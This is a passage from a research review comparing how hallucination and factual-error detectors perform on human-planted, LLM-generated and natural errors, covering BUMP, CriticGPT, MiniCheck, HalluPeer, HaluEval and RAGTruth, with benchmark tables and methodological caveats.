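In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers insert one error into reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail. For example, one worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign" in a summary about football clubs that needed more homegrown players. Each of the 889 resulting pairs consists of an original summary and an edited version that differs as little as possible. For 693 pairs, the team told the worker which type of error to make: an intrinsic or extrinsic error in a predicate, entity or circumstance, or a coreference error. For the other 196, workers could choose the type.

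The pairs allow two tests. In the ranking test, a detector succeeds if it scores the edited summary lower than the original. In the classification test, it scores each summary separately, and ROC-AUC compares the scores across all articles. Suppose a detector gives the faithful Eiffel Tower summary 0.70 and the Wednesday summary 0.65, and gives a similar pair about another article 0.50 and 0.45. It ranks both pairs correctly. But the Wednesday summary scores higher than the faithful summary of the other article, so ROC-AUC is only 75% and no threshold classifies all four correctly. Someone with a single summary to check needs a detector that does well on the classification test.

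A different detector did best on each test. BARTScore, which uses the probability that the summarisation model BART would write a given summary of the article, correctly ranked 92% of the pairs with a specified error type, but its ROC-AUC for classification was only 60%. A wrong word usually lowers a summary's probability, but so does an unusual topic or style, so scores for different articles are hard to compare. QAFactEval, the question-answering detector, was best at classification, with a ROC-AUC of 71.5%.

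BARTScore's success at ranking also suggests a difference between planted and natural errors. Most of the workers' edits made the summary less probable according to BART, whereas a natural error is wording that a summariser gave a high probability. *BUMP* does not include pairs with natural errors, and BARTScore might do worse on them.

### Whether the ranking of detectors carries over

To test evaluation transfer, Ma and colleagues compared their results with published scores on three sets of natural errors. QAGS-C is the closest match, because it also consists of CNN/DailyMail summaries, with a balance of faithful and unfaithful ones. The table gives results in per cent, and its two *BUMP* columns use the 693 pairs with a specified error type. BLEURT and BERTScore are general measures of text similarity, and Q² is another question-answering detector.

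| Detector | *BUMP*, pairs ranked correctly | *BUMP*, ROC-AUC | QAGS-C, ROC-AUC | FRANK, ROC-AUC | SummEval, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 | – | – | – |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 78.8 |
| QuestEval | 78.6 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 84.0 | 70.1 |
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 73.5 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 | 80.9 | 89.1 | 81.7 |
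| BLEURT | 74.5 | 55.1 | 71.6 | 82.8 | 66.7 |
| BERTScore | 81.4 | 55.0 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 77.2 |

Every detector with scores on both planted and natural errors did worse on the planted ones, and the detectors' ranking also changed. QuestEval scored higher than SummaC on the planted errors in *BUMP*, but SummaC did better on all three natural sets. Q², however, ranked first of the seven detectors on *BUMP* and first or second on each natural set.

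A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For these seven detectors, the ROC-AUC ranking on *BUMP* has a correlation of 0.40 with the ranking on QAGS-C, 0.21 with FRANK and 0.04 with SummEval. The rankings on the natural sets correlate more strongly with one another, at 0.58 to 0.71. When workers could choose their own errors, the correlations with the same three sets were 0.39, 0.68 and 0.23. Seven detectors are too few for precise estimates, and some of their *BUMP* scores differ by less than a point, but the results give little support for choosing a detector by its score on planted errors.

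Ma and colleagues conclude that errors planted by people are harder to detect than those made by summarisation models. The design of the test may explain part of the gap. The two summaries in a *BUMP* pair differ by a single edit, whereas natural faithful and unfaithful summaries can also differ in length and in how much they copy from the article, which gives a detector extra clues. The team acknowledges that some reference summaries may already have been unfaithful. This matters little for the ranking test, since the edited version still has one more error, but the classification test counts those unfaithful references as faithful.

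### Summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied planted and natural flaws in the same experiment. Each summary answered a question about a passage. For each question, a person wrote an honest summary and a misleading one, and a language model wrote a third. The misleading summary had to be clearly and severely wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to notice. Its writer also recorded the intended flaw.

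Other people then looked for flaws, either without help or with up to eight critiques from the model that wrote the third summary.

| Summary | What counts as success | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | The reader reports any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Written to mislead | The reader finds the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |

The critiques helped with both kinds of summary, but the table does not show that planted flaws are harder to find. Readers of a model-written summary could report anything, even something trivial or mistaken, because nobody had a list of its natural flaws. To succeed on a misleading summary, they had to find one particular flaw. Also, many of the reported flaws were omissions rather than hallucinations.

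To check whether more critiques had simply led readers to accept more false complaints, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the complaints readers reported. The writers considered 73% of complaints valid when readers worked without the model's help and 71% when they had it, while valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. Saunders and colleagues did not run this check for natural flaws.

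The model had learned to write critiques mainly from human critiques of model-written summaries, so its success with misleading summaries is evidence that training on natural flaws transfers to planted ones. A developer who has only planted errors to train on needs that training to transfer to natural errors.

### What people choose to plant

Someone who plants an error has to know that it is an error. Saunders and colleagues' writers also had to explain theirs, so they had good reason to contradict something the passage clearly established. Annotators will rarely disagree about a summary that mixes up "foreign" and "homegrown". Model errors don't have to be deliberate or explainable, so they also include debatable inferences, such as calling Johnny "their son".

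Planted errors also tend to be confined to one place. *BUMP*'s instructions required a single minimal edit, and the team removed early attempts that only added or deleted sentences or phrases. By contrast, a summariser that merges two sentences can get several relations wrong at once, as in the goldfish example, where the summary gave one fish another's weight and length.

Finally, people plant errors that matter. In one passage from Saunders and colleagues' data, soldiers come for a girl's father, and the misleading summary changed "father" to "mother". Another passage concerns the death of a man called Mike at a golf course, and its misleading summary had Mike hiding in the woods to urinate. The honest summary of that passage contained a natural human slip, placing Mike at a "court" instead of a golf course. A reader without critiques gave the honest summary full marks, while a reader with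 critiques noticed the mistake. Natural errors can be serious too, but they also affect details that nobody would bother to falsify.

These features come partly from the instructions, but people's preferences also affect which errors they plant. When *BUMP*'s workers could choose the type of error, 123 of their 196 edits (63%) were extrinsic and only one was a coreference error, but in FRANK's labels, coreference errors were among the most common natural errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries. QAFactEval, the best classifier in *BUMP*, had a ROC-AUC of only 58% on coreference errors, compared with 67% to 78% on the other specified types. A test set made only of freely chosen errors would contain too few coreference errors to reveal this weakness.

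Letting workers choose the type of error can also produce subtler errors. One summary described thieves who entered a building through its "communal elevator shaft". A worker who was told which type of error to insert replaced the shaft with a staircase, and 9 of 12 detectors ranked the original and edited summaries correctly. A worker who could choose the type changed "communal" to "private", and only 4 detectors ranked that pair correctly. To catch the second edit, a detector must connect "private" with the information in the article that several businesses use the elevator.

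### A critic trained on bugs planted in code

The best-known test of training on human-planted errors used code rather than summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reads a programming question and an answer and writes comments on possible bugs.

To train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They had access to an existing LLM critic and were asked to plant bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this. The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. These comparisons trained a reward model to predict how people would rate a critique,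 and CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The team tested CriticGPT on new planted bugs and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and an earlier reviewer had caught. Contractors preferred critiques by models to those by people more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs. Training on planted bugs thus produced a critic that was useful on natural ones, though its advantage over people was smaller.

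The drop need not mean that CriticGPT was worse at finding natural bugs. A person had already caught every bug in the natural set, so they were probably easier for human reviewers to find. McAleese and colleagues found that the natural bugs were less severe and that human critiques of them were more often comprehensive. A natural test set that contains only errors somebody has noticed cannot measure how well a detector finds errors that people missed.

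Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT, which was not specially trained as a critic, avoids the problem of human reviewers finding one set of bugs easier than the other. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to fewer invented problems and fewer trivial complaints, so the preference does not show how many more bugs CriticGPT caught. Before the team added a search step that selects longer critiques, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. It had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted, and the team also blames its more cautious style and smaller training budget. Against a version of ChatGPT with a similar budget, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs.

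McAleese and colleagues call the rate of invented problems "still quite high". Human critiques contained the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, followed by those of people working with CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. In one example, CriticGPT correctly flagged that a program's check for files in a directory called "/safedir" would also accept files in similarly named directories, but it exaggerated other issues in the same code. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more, so the search step has an adjustable setting for length.

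Another experiment tested CriticGPT on natural errors that a first reviewer had missed. It examined ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found natural errors outside code, although about three-quarters of its reports did not substantially lower the rating.

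However, it did not help with hard programming competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two ChatGPT solutions was correct, and critiques from an early version made no significant difference. The team suspects that finding these bugs required more computation than a single critique used.

### Why planted bugs were useful for training

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons involving unaltered code. At the same training budget, these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to automated evaluations by GPT-4. The more natural data was probably less useful because its labels were lower in quality.

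When contractors compare critiques of unaltered code, they may not know whether the code contains a serious bug or whether a critique has missed one. Style can then sway their ratings, and they may be unable to check obscure technical claims. A planted bug gives them a known error to check for. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug, and the team suspects that this produced a better reward model. The planted data also contained more serious bugs to learn from, in code that ChatGPT had mostly written.

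The comparison does not show that planted bugs are better than natural bugs with equally clear descriptions, because the team did not train a critic on natural bugs of that kind. A similar experiment for summaries would compare planted hallucinations with natural ones in which annotators had marked the exact unsupported words. Goyal and Durrett's results on XSum suggest that such marks make natural errors much more useful.

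McAleese and colleagues also checked whether altered code contained obvious traces of tampering. They trained classifiers to distinguish it from unaltered code. Small models performed poorly, and larger ones did better, which could mean that they detected the bugs, the traces or both. The team lists the difference between planted and natural bugs as a key limitation, along with the short programs in its tests. Real bugs can also be spread across many lines, whereas CriticGPT's training focused on errors that a reviewer can point to in one place.

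### Later critics and planted errors

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment. Their newer code reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs, and they gave up some recall to reduce false alarms. On known bugs in OpenAI's own code, it caught a larger share of those in human-written code than in AI-written code. The two sets of code may differ in other ways, and the comparison covers only bugs that people had found. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a detector will have the same recall on human mistakes, planted or otherwise, as on a model's.

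McAleese and colleagues had proposed training models to plant the bugs, hoping this would produce more natural errors. Later attempts to have models plant errors, in mathematics and code rather than summaries, have had mixed results. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model asked to insert errors into mathematical solutions tended to choose simple ones, such as misreading a basic property of absolute values. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), models introduced many of the flaws, and human experts reviewed them and sometimes rewrote them.

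Matching the types of natural errors may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) studied which mistakes models tended to make in reasoning tasks and inserted similar ones into 20% of the training solutions. This did not teach models to correct themselves.

Two studies of code repair, a different task from detection, had more encouraging results. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had AI agents add features to existing software and collected the bugs the agents introduced by accident. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results two percentage points better than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. *BuggyMLE* (2026) used bugs deliberately inserted in machine-learning code, and an expert judged 27 of 30 plausible. Training on them slightly improved performance on a separate coding benchmark. Models were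 least often able to repair the bugs that an LLM judge rated most realistic, so a test made of less realistic bugs would have overstated the models' ability.

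## MiniCheck and later detectors trained on text written by an LLM

Planting errors by hand is slow, so many recent training sets use text written by an LLM. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett created an influential example to train their detectors. Their first method keeps a human-written claim unchanged and has GPT-4 write sources for it. Some of these sources support the claim, and others lack one piece of information needed to support it. FactCC and Falsesum instead alter the summary, which can leave odd wording.

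### One claim, several sources

The method starts from about 400 sentences in Wikipedia. According to one of them, over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. An example passes through five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. This claim has two, the number of people at the stadium and the stadium's capacity.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence gives the old figure of 1,500 and the other mentions a renovation that doubled it.
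3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes the content of all four sentences but does not draw the conclusions. This article supports the whole claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more articles, each without one of the four sentences. The team discarded 53% of these because they still supported the claim.
5. The team pairs each article with each fact alone and with both facts together.

The table gives the labels for four articles about the stadium.

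| What the article leaves out | Over 5,000 people at the stadium | Capacity of 3,000 | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | supported | supported | supported |
| The renovation | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| The old capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| The caravan and its size | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

To accept the capacity in the first article, a detector has to connect the renovation with the old figure. It cannot determine the label from the claim's wording alone, because every claim in the table is supported in some rows and unsupported in others. But the longest claim is unsupported in three of the four rows, so a classifier could gain a little accuracy by favoring the "unsupported" label for long claims.

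Articles written by GPT-4 may differ from real ones, so a second method starts from about 300 news articles. The team cut each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarised each part in a sentence of at most 15 words. The team then deleted one source sentence at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary sentence with the other two parts of its article, which sometimes support it indirectly. For example, the summary of one part of an article about the Hollywood strikes mentions a potential loss of $500 million, and another part supports this with an estimate of $400 million to $600 million.

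Both methods create errors mainly by removing support, so most of the errors are extrinsic. MiniCheck's examples of contradiction come largely from the 21,000 human-written ANLI entailment pairs that the team added to its 14,000 synthetic examples.

About a fifth of the synthetic labels may be wrong. Tang, Laban and Durrett had three people label 80 examples and settle their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels 80% of the time for the first method and 78% for the second. Individual annotators matched them 85% and 88% of the time, so some of the examples are debatable. In one, the claim is that a woman married in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but the article mentions only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

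### Results on LLM-AggreFact

The MiniCheck paper combines ten existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark with about 13,000 test claims, to test its detector on natural errors. The paper excludes HaluEval and another dataset because an LLM was asked to write their errors. Nine of the ten datasets contain ordinary model output, and the tenth contains claims from Wikipedia.

Only four of the datasets consist of summaries: two of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries by later fine-tuned models, and two of LLM summaries of interviews and council meetings. The rest are mostly answers to questions. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The last column uses thresholds tuned on labelled examples from each dataset, and the others use a threshold fixed in advance.

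| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Interviews | Meetings | All ten | All ten, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 75.3 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.2 | 72.4 | 74.1 | 82.4 | 74.1 | – |
| MiniCheck | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| AlignScore | 52.4 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| Goyal and Durrett's arc detector | 50.8 | 59.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
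| SummaC, trained version | 65.2 | 54.5 | 63.7 | 62.8 | 62.1 | 71.3 |

The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and did about as well as GPT-4. On the four summary datasets it averaged 73.8%, compared with GPT-4's 73.6%. Running the whole benchmark cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, at 2024 prices.

MiniCheck's lead over older detectors depends on how the threshold is set. The trained version of SummaC, which learned its weights from FactCC's synthetic errors, is 12.6 points behind with a fixed threshold but 3.8 points behind when the threshold is tuned for each dataset. SummaC therefore separated good claims from bad ones fairly well within each dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. MiniCheck is more useful to someone who has no labelled summaries for tuning a threshold, but the fixed-threshold scores overstate how much better it is at recognising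 errors.

### What the synthetic examples add

*MiniCheck* also reports results for models trained on only part of the data. Removing the articles written by GPT-4 lowered average balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 72.7%, and removing the examples based on real articles lowered it to 71.5%. Training on the ANLI pairs alone gave 59.9%. On the LLM summaries of interviews and meetings, the ANLI-only model scored 54% and 56%, little better than guessing, while the full model scored 74% and 77%.

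More than half of the 14.8-point improvement from the synthetic examples came from scores that worked better with a fixed threshold. With tuned thresholds, the ANLI-only model scored 69.1%, and the benefit of the synthetic examples fell to 6.0 points. A shortage of ANLI data does not explain the low baseline, since the same base model trained on all 163,000 ANLI pairs reached only 61.4%.

The benefit was also smaller for AlignScore, a stronger starting model that had already been trained on 4.7 million examples from many tasks. Further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples raised its score from 70.4% to 72.7% with a fixed threshold, and from 72.2% to 73.7% with tuned thresholds.

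The team also tested simpler procedures, in which GPT-4 directly wrote articles that did or didn't support a claim, or inserted errors into summary sentences. Detectors trained on these examples did poorly on new examples from the five-step method and its counterpart for real articles, and one scored below chance. But the test data was all synthetic, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra steps help detectors find natural errors.

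MiniCheck does not need to split sentences into atomic facts when it checks a summary, probably because its training examples already require it to check every fact in a sentence. Splitting sentences first lowered its average score by 1.4 points and required two to four times as many checks.

### MiniCheck's successors and newer LLM judges

MiniCheck's successors include FactCG, which scored 77.2% on LLM-AggreFact, and a larger MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters. Two studies have compared MiniCheck models with newer LLM judges.

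In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck averaged 79.9 on the four summary datasets in LLM-AggreFact. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini averaged 80.2 and 83.6. GPT-4o averaged 79.4 with instructions alone and 85.7 when the prompt included a few worked examples. The examples seem to have been enough to put a general model ahead of MiniCheck. These scores are well above those that Tang, Laban and Durrett reported for the same datasets, so only comparisons within the study are reliable.

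*From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on SummEval, which has 1,600 CNN/DailyMail summaries, 294 of them unfaithful. On macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 78.6, just ahead of Qwen3-32B at 78.2 and OpenAI's o4-mini at 77.9. The original MiniCheck scored 76.2 and FactCG only 61.0, perhaps because FactCG's default threshold did not suit these summaries. Across all seven datasets in the study, six of which involve question answering, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averaged 68.5 and o4-mini 82.6.

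So in 2025 a small detector could still match an LLM judge on summaries by older models, but not on a wider range of tasks. Stronger models have since superseded the judges in both studies, and neither study compares the small detectors with these newer models.

*FISCAL* (2025) adapted the larger MiniCheck to finance by training it on synthetic financial claims. The model's F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.86 on new claims from the same synthetic dataset, and from 0.53 to 0.61 on Fin-Fact, a separate set of financial claims. The gain on Fin-Fact was less than half the gain on the synthetic claims.

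### Rewriting a model's own answers

An LLM judge's score can also fall as summarisers improve. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-3.5 judge had an F1 of 0.78 on summaries from a 2020 dataset and 0.13 on a late-2023 dataset that included summaries by GPT-4. Some of this drop may reflect a lower base rate of hallucinations, but it still gives developers a reason to make new training data for each new model.

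The team's own method does this by altering the target model's ordinary output. GPT-4 first answers as a chatbot, using a set of supplied facts. It then rewrites each answer twice, once to make it faithful and once to add a hallucination, without being given a list of error types. The experiments use dialogue rather than summaries, but the team expects the prompts to adapt easily to summarisation.

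The test used natural errors. Crowd workers labelled ordinary chatbot answers, and the team kept the 312 with the most reliable labels. A small detector trained on the rewritten answers had a macro-F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the same model trained on HaluEval's dialogue errors and 0.63 for one trained on entity swaps. On a second dialogue dataset, with answers from four older systems, it scored only slightly higher than the best earlier synthetic method (0.47 compared with 0.46).

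The rewritten answers' mix of errors may explain the larger gain, because it was closer to the natural mix than HaluEval's was. In the natural answers, 54% of hallucinations added an attribute to something already under discussion and 5% introduced a new entity. Those shares were 53% and 16% in the rewritten answers, and 44% and 37% in HaluEval. But 31% of the natural errors fitted none of the team's named patterns, compared with 5% of the rewritten ones.

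The rewriting was much better at adding errors than at removing them. In a manual check of 100 cases, 95% of the answers meant to contain a hallucination were unfaithful, but only 51% of those meant to be faithful were. About half of the detector's "faithful" training examples therefore contained errors. They were still useful, since the detector's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.68 when Zhang and colleagues replaced them with the chatbot's original answers, of which 41% were faithful.

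### High scores on synthetic tests

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, also studied dialogue, but gave the LLM three types of error to make: nonsensical answers, irrelevant content and confusion between entities. For each type, the LLM wrote three candidates, scored them for how hallucinated and plausible they were, and kept the best. The prompt also described the tone, length and style of the faithful answers, so that a detector couldn't tell hallucinated answers from faithful ones by style alone.

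The resulting detectors had an average F1 of 0.94 on new errors from the generator used for their training data, and 0.85 on errors written by other LLMs. In one dialogue dataset, removing entity confusion from the training data cut F1 on that type of error from 0.86 to 0.45. The datasets contain three hallucinated answers for each faithful one. If the test sets have the same mix and F1 treats hallucinations as positives, a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.86. Xie and colleagues warn that the scores may not match performance in production.

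*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries, though of an unusual kind. The team started with Mozilla bug reports that already had separate sections for how to reproduce the bug, what happened and what should have happened. An LLM rewrote each report as one paragraph, which served as the source, and the original report served as its summary. An LLM added, removed or reordered details in half of the summaries.

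On 1,354 synthetic test cases, the best detector had a macro-F1 of 0.89, up from 0.68 before training. It correctly identified 95% of the additions but only 38% of the removals, which are omissions, not hallucinations. Some "faithful" labels may also be wrong. If the LLM dropped a detail when it rewrote a report as a source paragraph, the unaltered report would contain something its source does not support. Nirujan and colleagues removed about a quarter of the rewritten reports to limit the loss of details.

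The team also examined natural errors by having Llama 3.2 summarise 80 bug reports in the ordinary way. Annotators found missing information in 47.9% of the output and fabricated content in 12.3%. Omissions were about four times as common as fabrications, whereas the synthetic data contains equal numbers of additions and removals. The score of 0.89 comes only from the synthetic cases, so it cannot show whether that difference matters.

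A similar limit applies to *InFi-Check* (2026), which used one synthesis procedure to make both its 15,660 training examples and its benchmark. People checked the benchmark, which should make its labels more reliable, but its errors are still synthetic.

### Synthetic diagnosis data tested on SummEval

Liu and colleagues trained a detector on synthetic data, tested it on natural summary errors, and reported the same model's score before training. Besides giving a verdict, the detector performs what the team calls diagnosis, in which it identifies the false sentences, explains what is wrong and writes a correction.

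LLMs wrote the tasks and answers for the training data, based on Wikipedia articles. The team then altered the articles or the answers. Some changes swapped an entity, such as a red rose for a pink one. Others deleted information from the source or replaced an exact figure with an approximate one, such as 3,900 people with "nearly 4,000". Several LLMs and existing detectors, including MiniCheck, checked the labels. The resulting dataset had 18,453 examples, of which 7,640 were summaries and the rest involved logic or mathematics.

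The team trained Qwen3-4B on these examples with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the correct format, verdict and location. The table gives macro-F1 on SummEval.

| How the model answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Without it | 66.4 | 70.8 |

Training on synthetic errors did not improve the model's detection of natural errors in summaries when it reasoned before answering. The training did improve detection when the model answered directly, but the model still did worse that way than when it reasoned without the training. The team had trained the model only in reasoning mode, so the gain must have carried over to direct answering.

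With reasoning, the same training raised the score on HaluEval's synthetic question-answering errors from 75.2 to 84.0. It also raised the score on RAGTruth's natural question-answering errors from 61.3 to 68.5, so the training helped with some natural errors even though it brought no gain on SummEval. SummEval's annotators may have accepted small changes such as "nearly 4,000", which the detector had learned to examine. Summaries also made up less than half of the training data, which may help explain the lack of a gain.

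### HalluPeer: 20 errors and 252 false alarms

*HalluPeer* has the clearest count of false alarms on natural text. It covers peer reviews of scientific papers, and its natural errors are reviewers' mistakes. For example, one reviewer wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3, when the paper named Phi-2.

To create the synthetic errors, the team started with nine broad types, such as wrong numbers and exaggeration. Three LLMs divided these into narrower types, and experts removed overlaps, leaving a tree of 265 categories. Another LLM then chose types that suited each sentence of a human-written review, so a sentence without a number would not get a number error. Qwen3-32B rewrote the sentence to include the error, and a final check discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning.

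After training on altered ICLR reviews, the detectors faced the 1,161 natural NeurIPS reviews. The appendix confirms that the unit is the whole review, with 20 positives and 1,141 negatives. The best trained detector flagged all 20 positives and 252 negatives, so

false-positive rate = 252 / 1,141 = 22.1%

precision = 20 / (20 + 252) = 7.4%

About 13 of every 14 alarms were false. Someone using the detector would still have had only 272 reviews to read instead of 1,161.

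A separate check gave a similar result. The team ran a trained detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 of the passages it flagged. Only 11 (5.5%) were real errors. In some of the false alarms, the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper itself, so the passage was faithful to its source.

The next table compares trained models with models that received only a prompt.

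| Detector | Errors found, out of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on synthetic errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |

Training on synthetic errors helped both Qwen models find more natural errors and reduced their false alarms by a quarter to a third. Because each trained model can be compared with an untrained counterpart, this is evidence that the training transfers to natural errors. The trained models were still not competitive with Claude Opus 4.7, which raised only three false alarms. Claude missed three errors that the trained Qwen3-32B caught, but with 20 errors in total, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

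The synthetic test overstated the benefit of training. On altered NeurIPS reviews, training on altered ICLR reviews raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 63% with a prompt alone to 86%, a gain of about 23 points. On the natural NeurIPS reviews, the same training raised its balanced accuracy by about six points, from 83% to 89%. The gain was smaller mainly because the model did much better on the natural reviews before this training. Reviewers' own mistakes may have been easier to spot than the injected ones, or the experts may have noticed mainly the obvious mistakes.

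The trained detector's precision fell from 87% on the synthetic reviews to 7% on the natural set, mostly because errors are much rarer in the natural set. Half of the synthetic reviews contained errors, so a precision of 87% and a recall of 85% mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 13% of the unaltered ones. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on the natural set would have been about 10%. The rise in the false-positive rate from 13% to 22% therefore explains only a small part of the fall.

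A summary detector with the same recall and false-positive rate could be much more useful, because LLM summaries often contain more errors than these reviews. If 42% of summaries contained a hallucination, as in Kornblith and colleagues' study of emergency visits, about 77% of the summaries it flagged would contain one. HalluPeer cannot show whether a detector trained on injected errors would keep the same false-positive rate on summaries.

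## HaluEval, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+: requested errors against natural ones

HalluPeer's team used 265 error categories and several models to produce its synthetic errors. A much simpler method is to ask an LLM for a wrong answer. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, consists mostly of these requested errors. Chen and colleagues ran the same detectors on HaluEval and on two sets of natural errors, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. One detector was almost perfect on HaluEval but did much worse on the other two. These experiments cover only question answering, although HaluEval and RAGTruth also contain summaries.

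### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took 10,000 examples each from existing datasets of question answering, dialogue and news summarisation, and had ChatGPT write a wrong counterpart to every correct answer. The news summaries come from CNN/DailyMail, where the human-written reference summary counts as correct. For question answering, they asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect" and described four kinds of error, such as contradicting the source or misreading the question. In one example from the prompt, U.S. Highway 60 leads to a road in Kentucky according to the source, and the wrong answer is U.S. Highway 70. For summaries, they described true additions, false additions and intrinsic errors.

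For each question, ChatGPT wrote two answers that were meant to be wrong, following two versions of the instructions, and then picked one. Its instructions for picking were to select the "best and correct answer", which was intended to keep the more convincing error. But if one of the answers was actually correct, ChatGPT would tend to pick it, and a correct answer would enter the benchmark labelled as a hallucination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their examples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions.

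When Li and colleagues used ChatGPT as a judge, it classified only 58.5% of the summaries correctly and missed roughly three-quarters of the unfaithful ones. In 80% of those it missed, the error was a true claim that the article didn't support, like the 1889 clause.

HaluEval also has a natural part, which Chen and colleagues did not use. It consists of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to user queries, and human annotators found hallucinations in 19.5% of them. Li and colleagues chose the queries for which three ChatGPT replies differed most, so the rate for typical queries was probably lower.

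### Natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six LLMs ordinary prompts for three tasks: answering a question from web passages, describing a business from structured data, and summarising a news article. Of the 17,790 responses, 5,658 are summaries. Two annotators marked the words in each response that the source didn't support, and a third review resolved large disagreements. The two annotators agreed on whether a response contained an error 91.8% of the time, and on the exact words 78.8%. Details that are true but missing from the source count as errors, but they carry an extra label so that users of the dataset can choose not to count them.

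In RAGTruth, about 31% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 28% of the summaries of more recent news contained an error. Error rates varied widely by model. GPT-3.5 made errors in 54 of its 943 summaries and Mistral-7B in 617. The two OpenAI models together wrote only 8% of the unfaithful summaries, so a detector's score on RAGTruth mostly reflects how well it catches the errors of small open models from 2023.

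For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues collected 3,224 answers by three LLMs to questions from five existing datasets. The source texts average about 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, the team dropped its least reliable annotators and had three people label each answer. One unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. An example answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the right dates and place but counts as unfaithful because it adds "over 50,000 casualties", a figure that the source lacks.

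Even with this procedure, the TRIVIA+ annotators disagreed about some natural errors. Their agreement score was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of a detector's mistakes on TRIVIA+ will therefore be on cases where careful people also disagree.

### Scores on the three benchmarks

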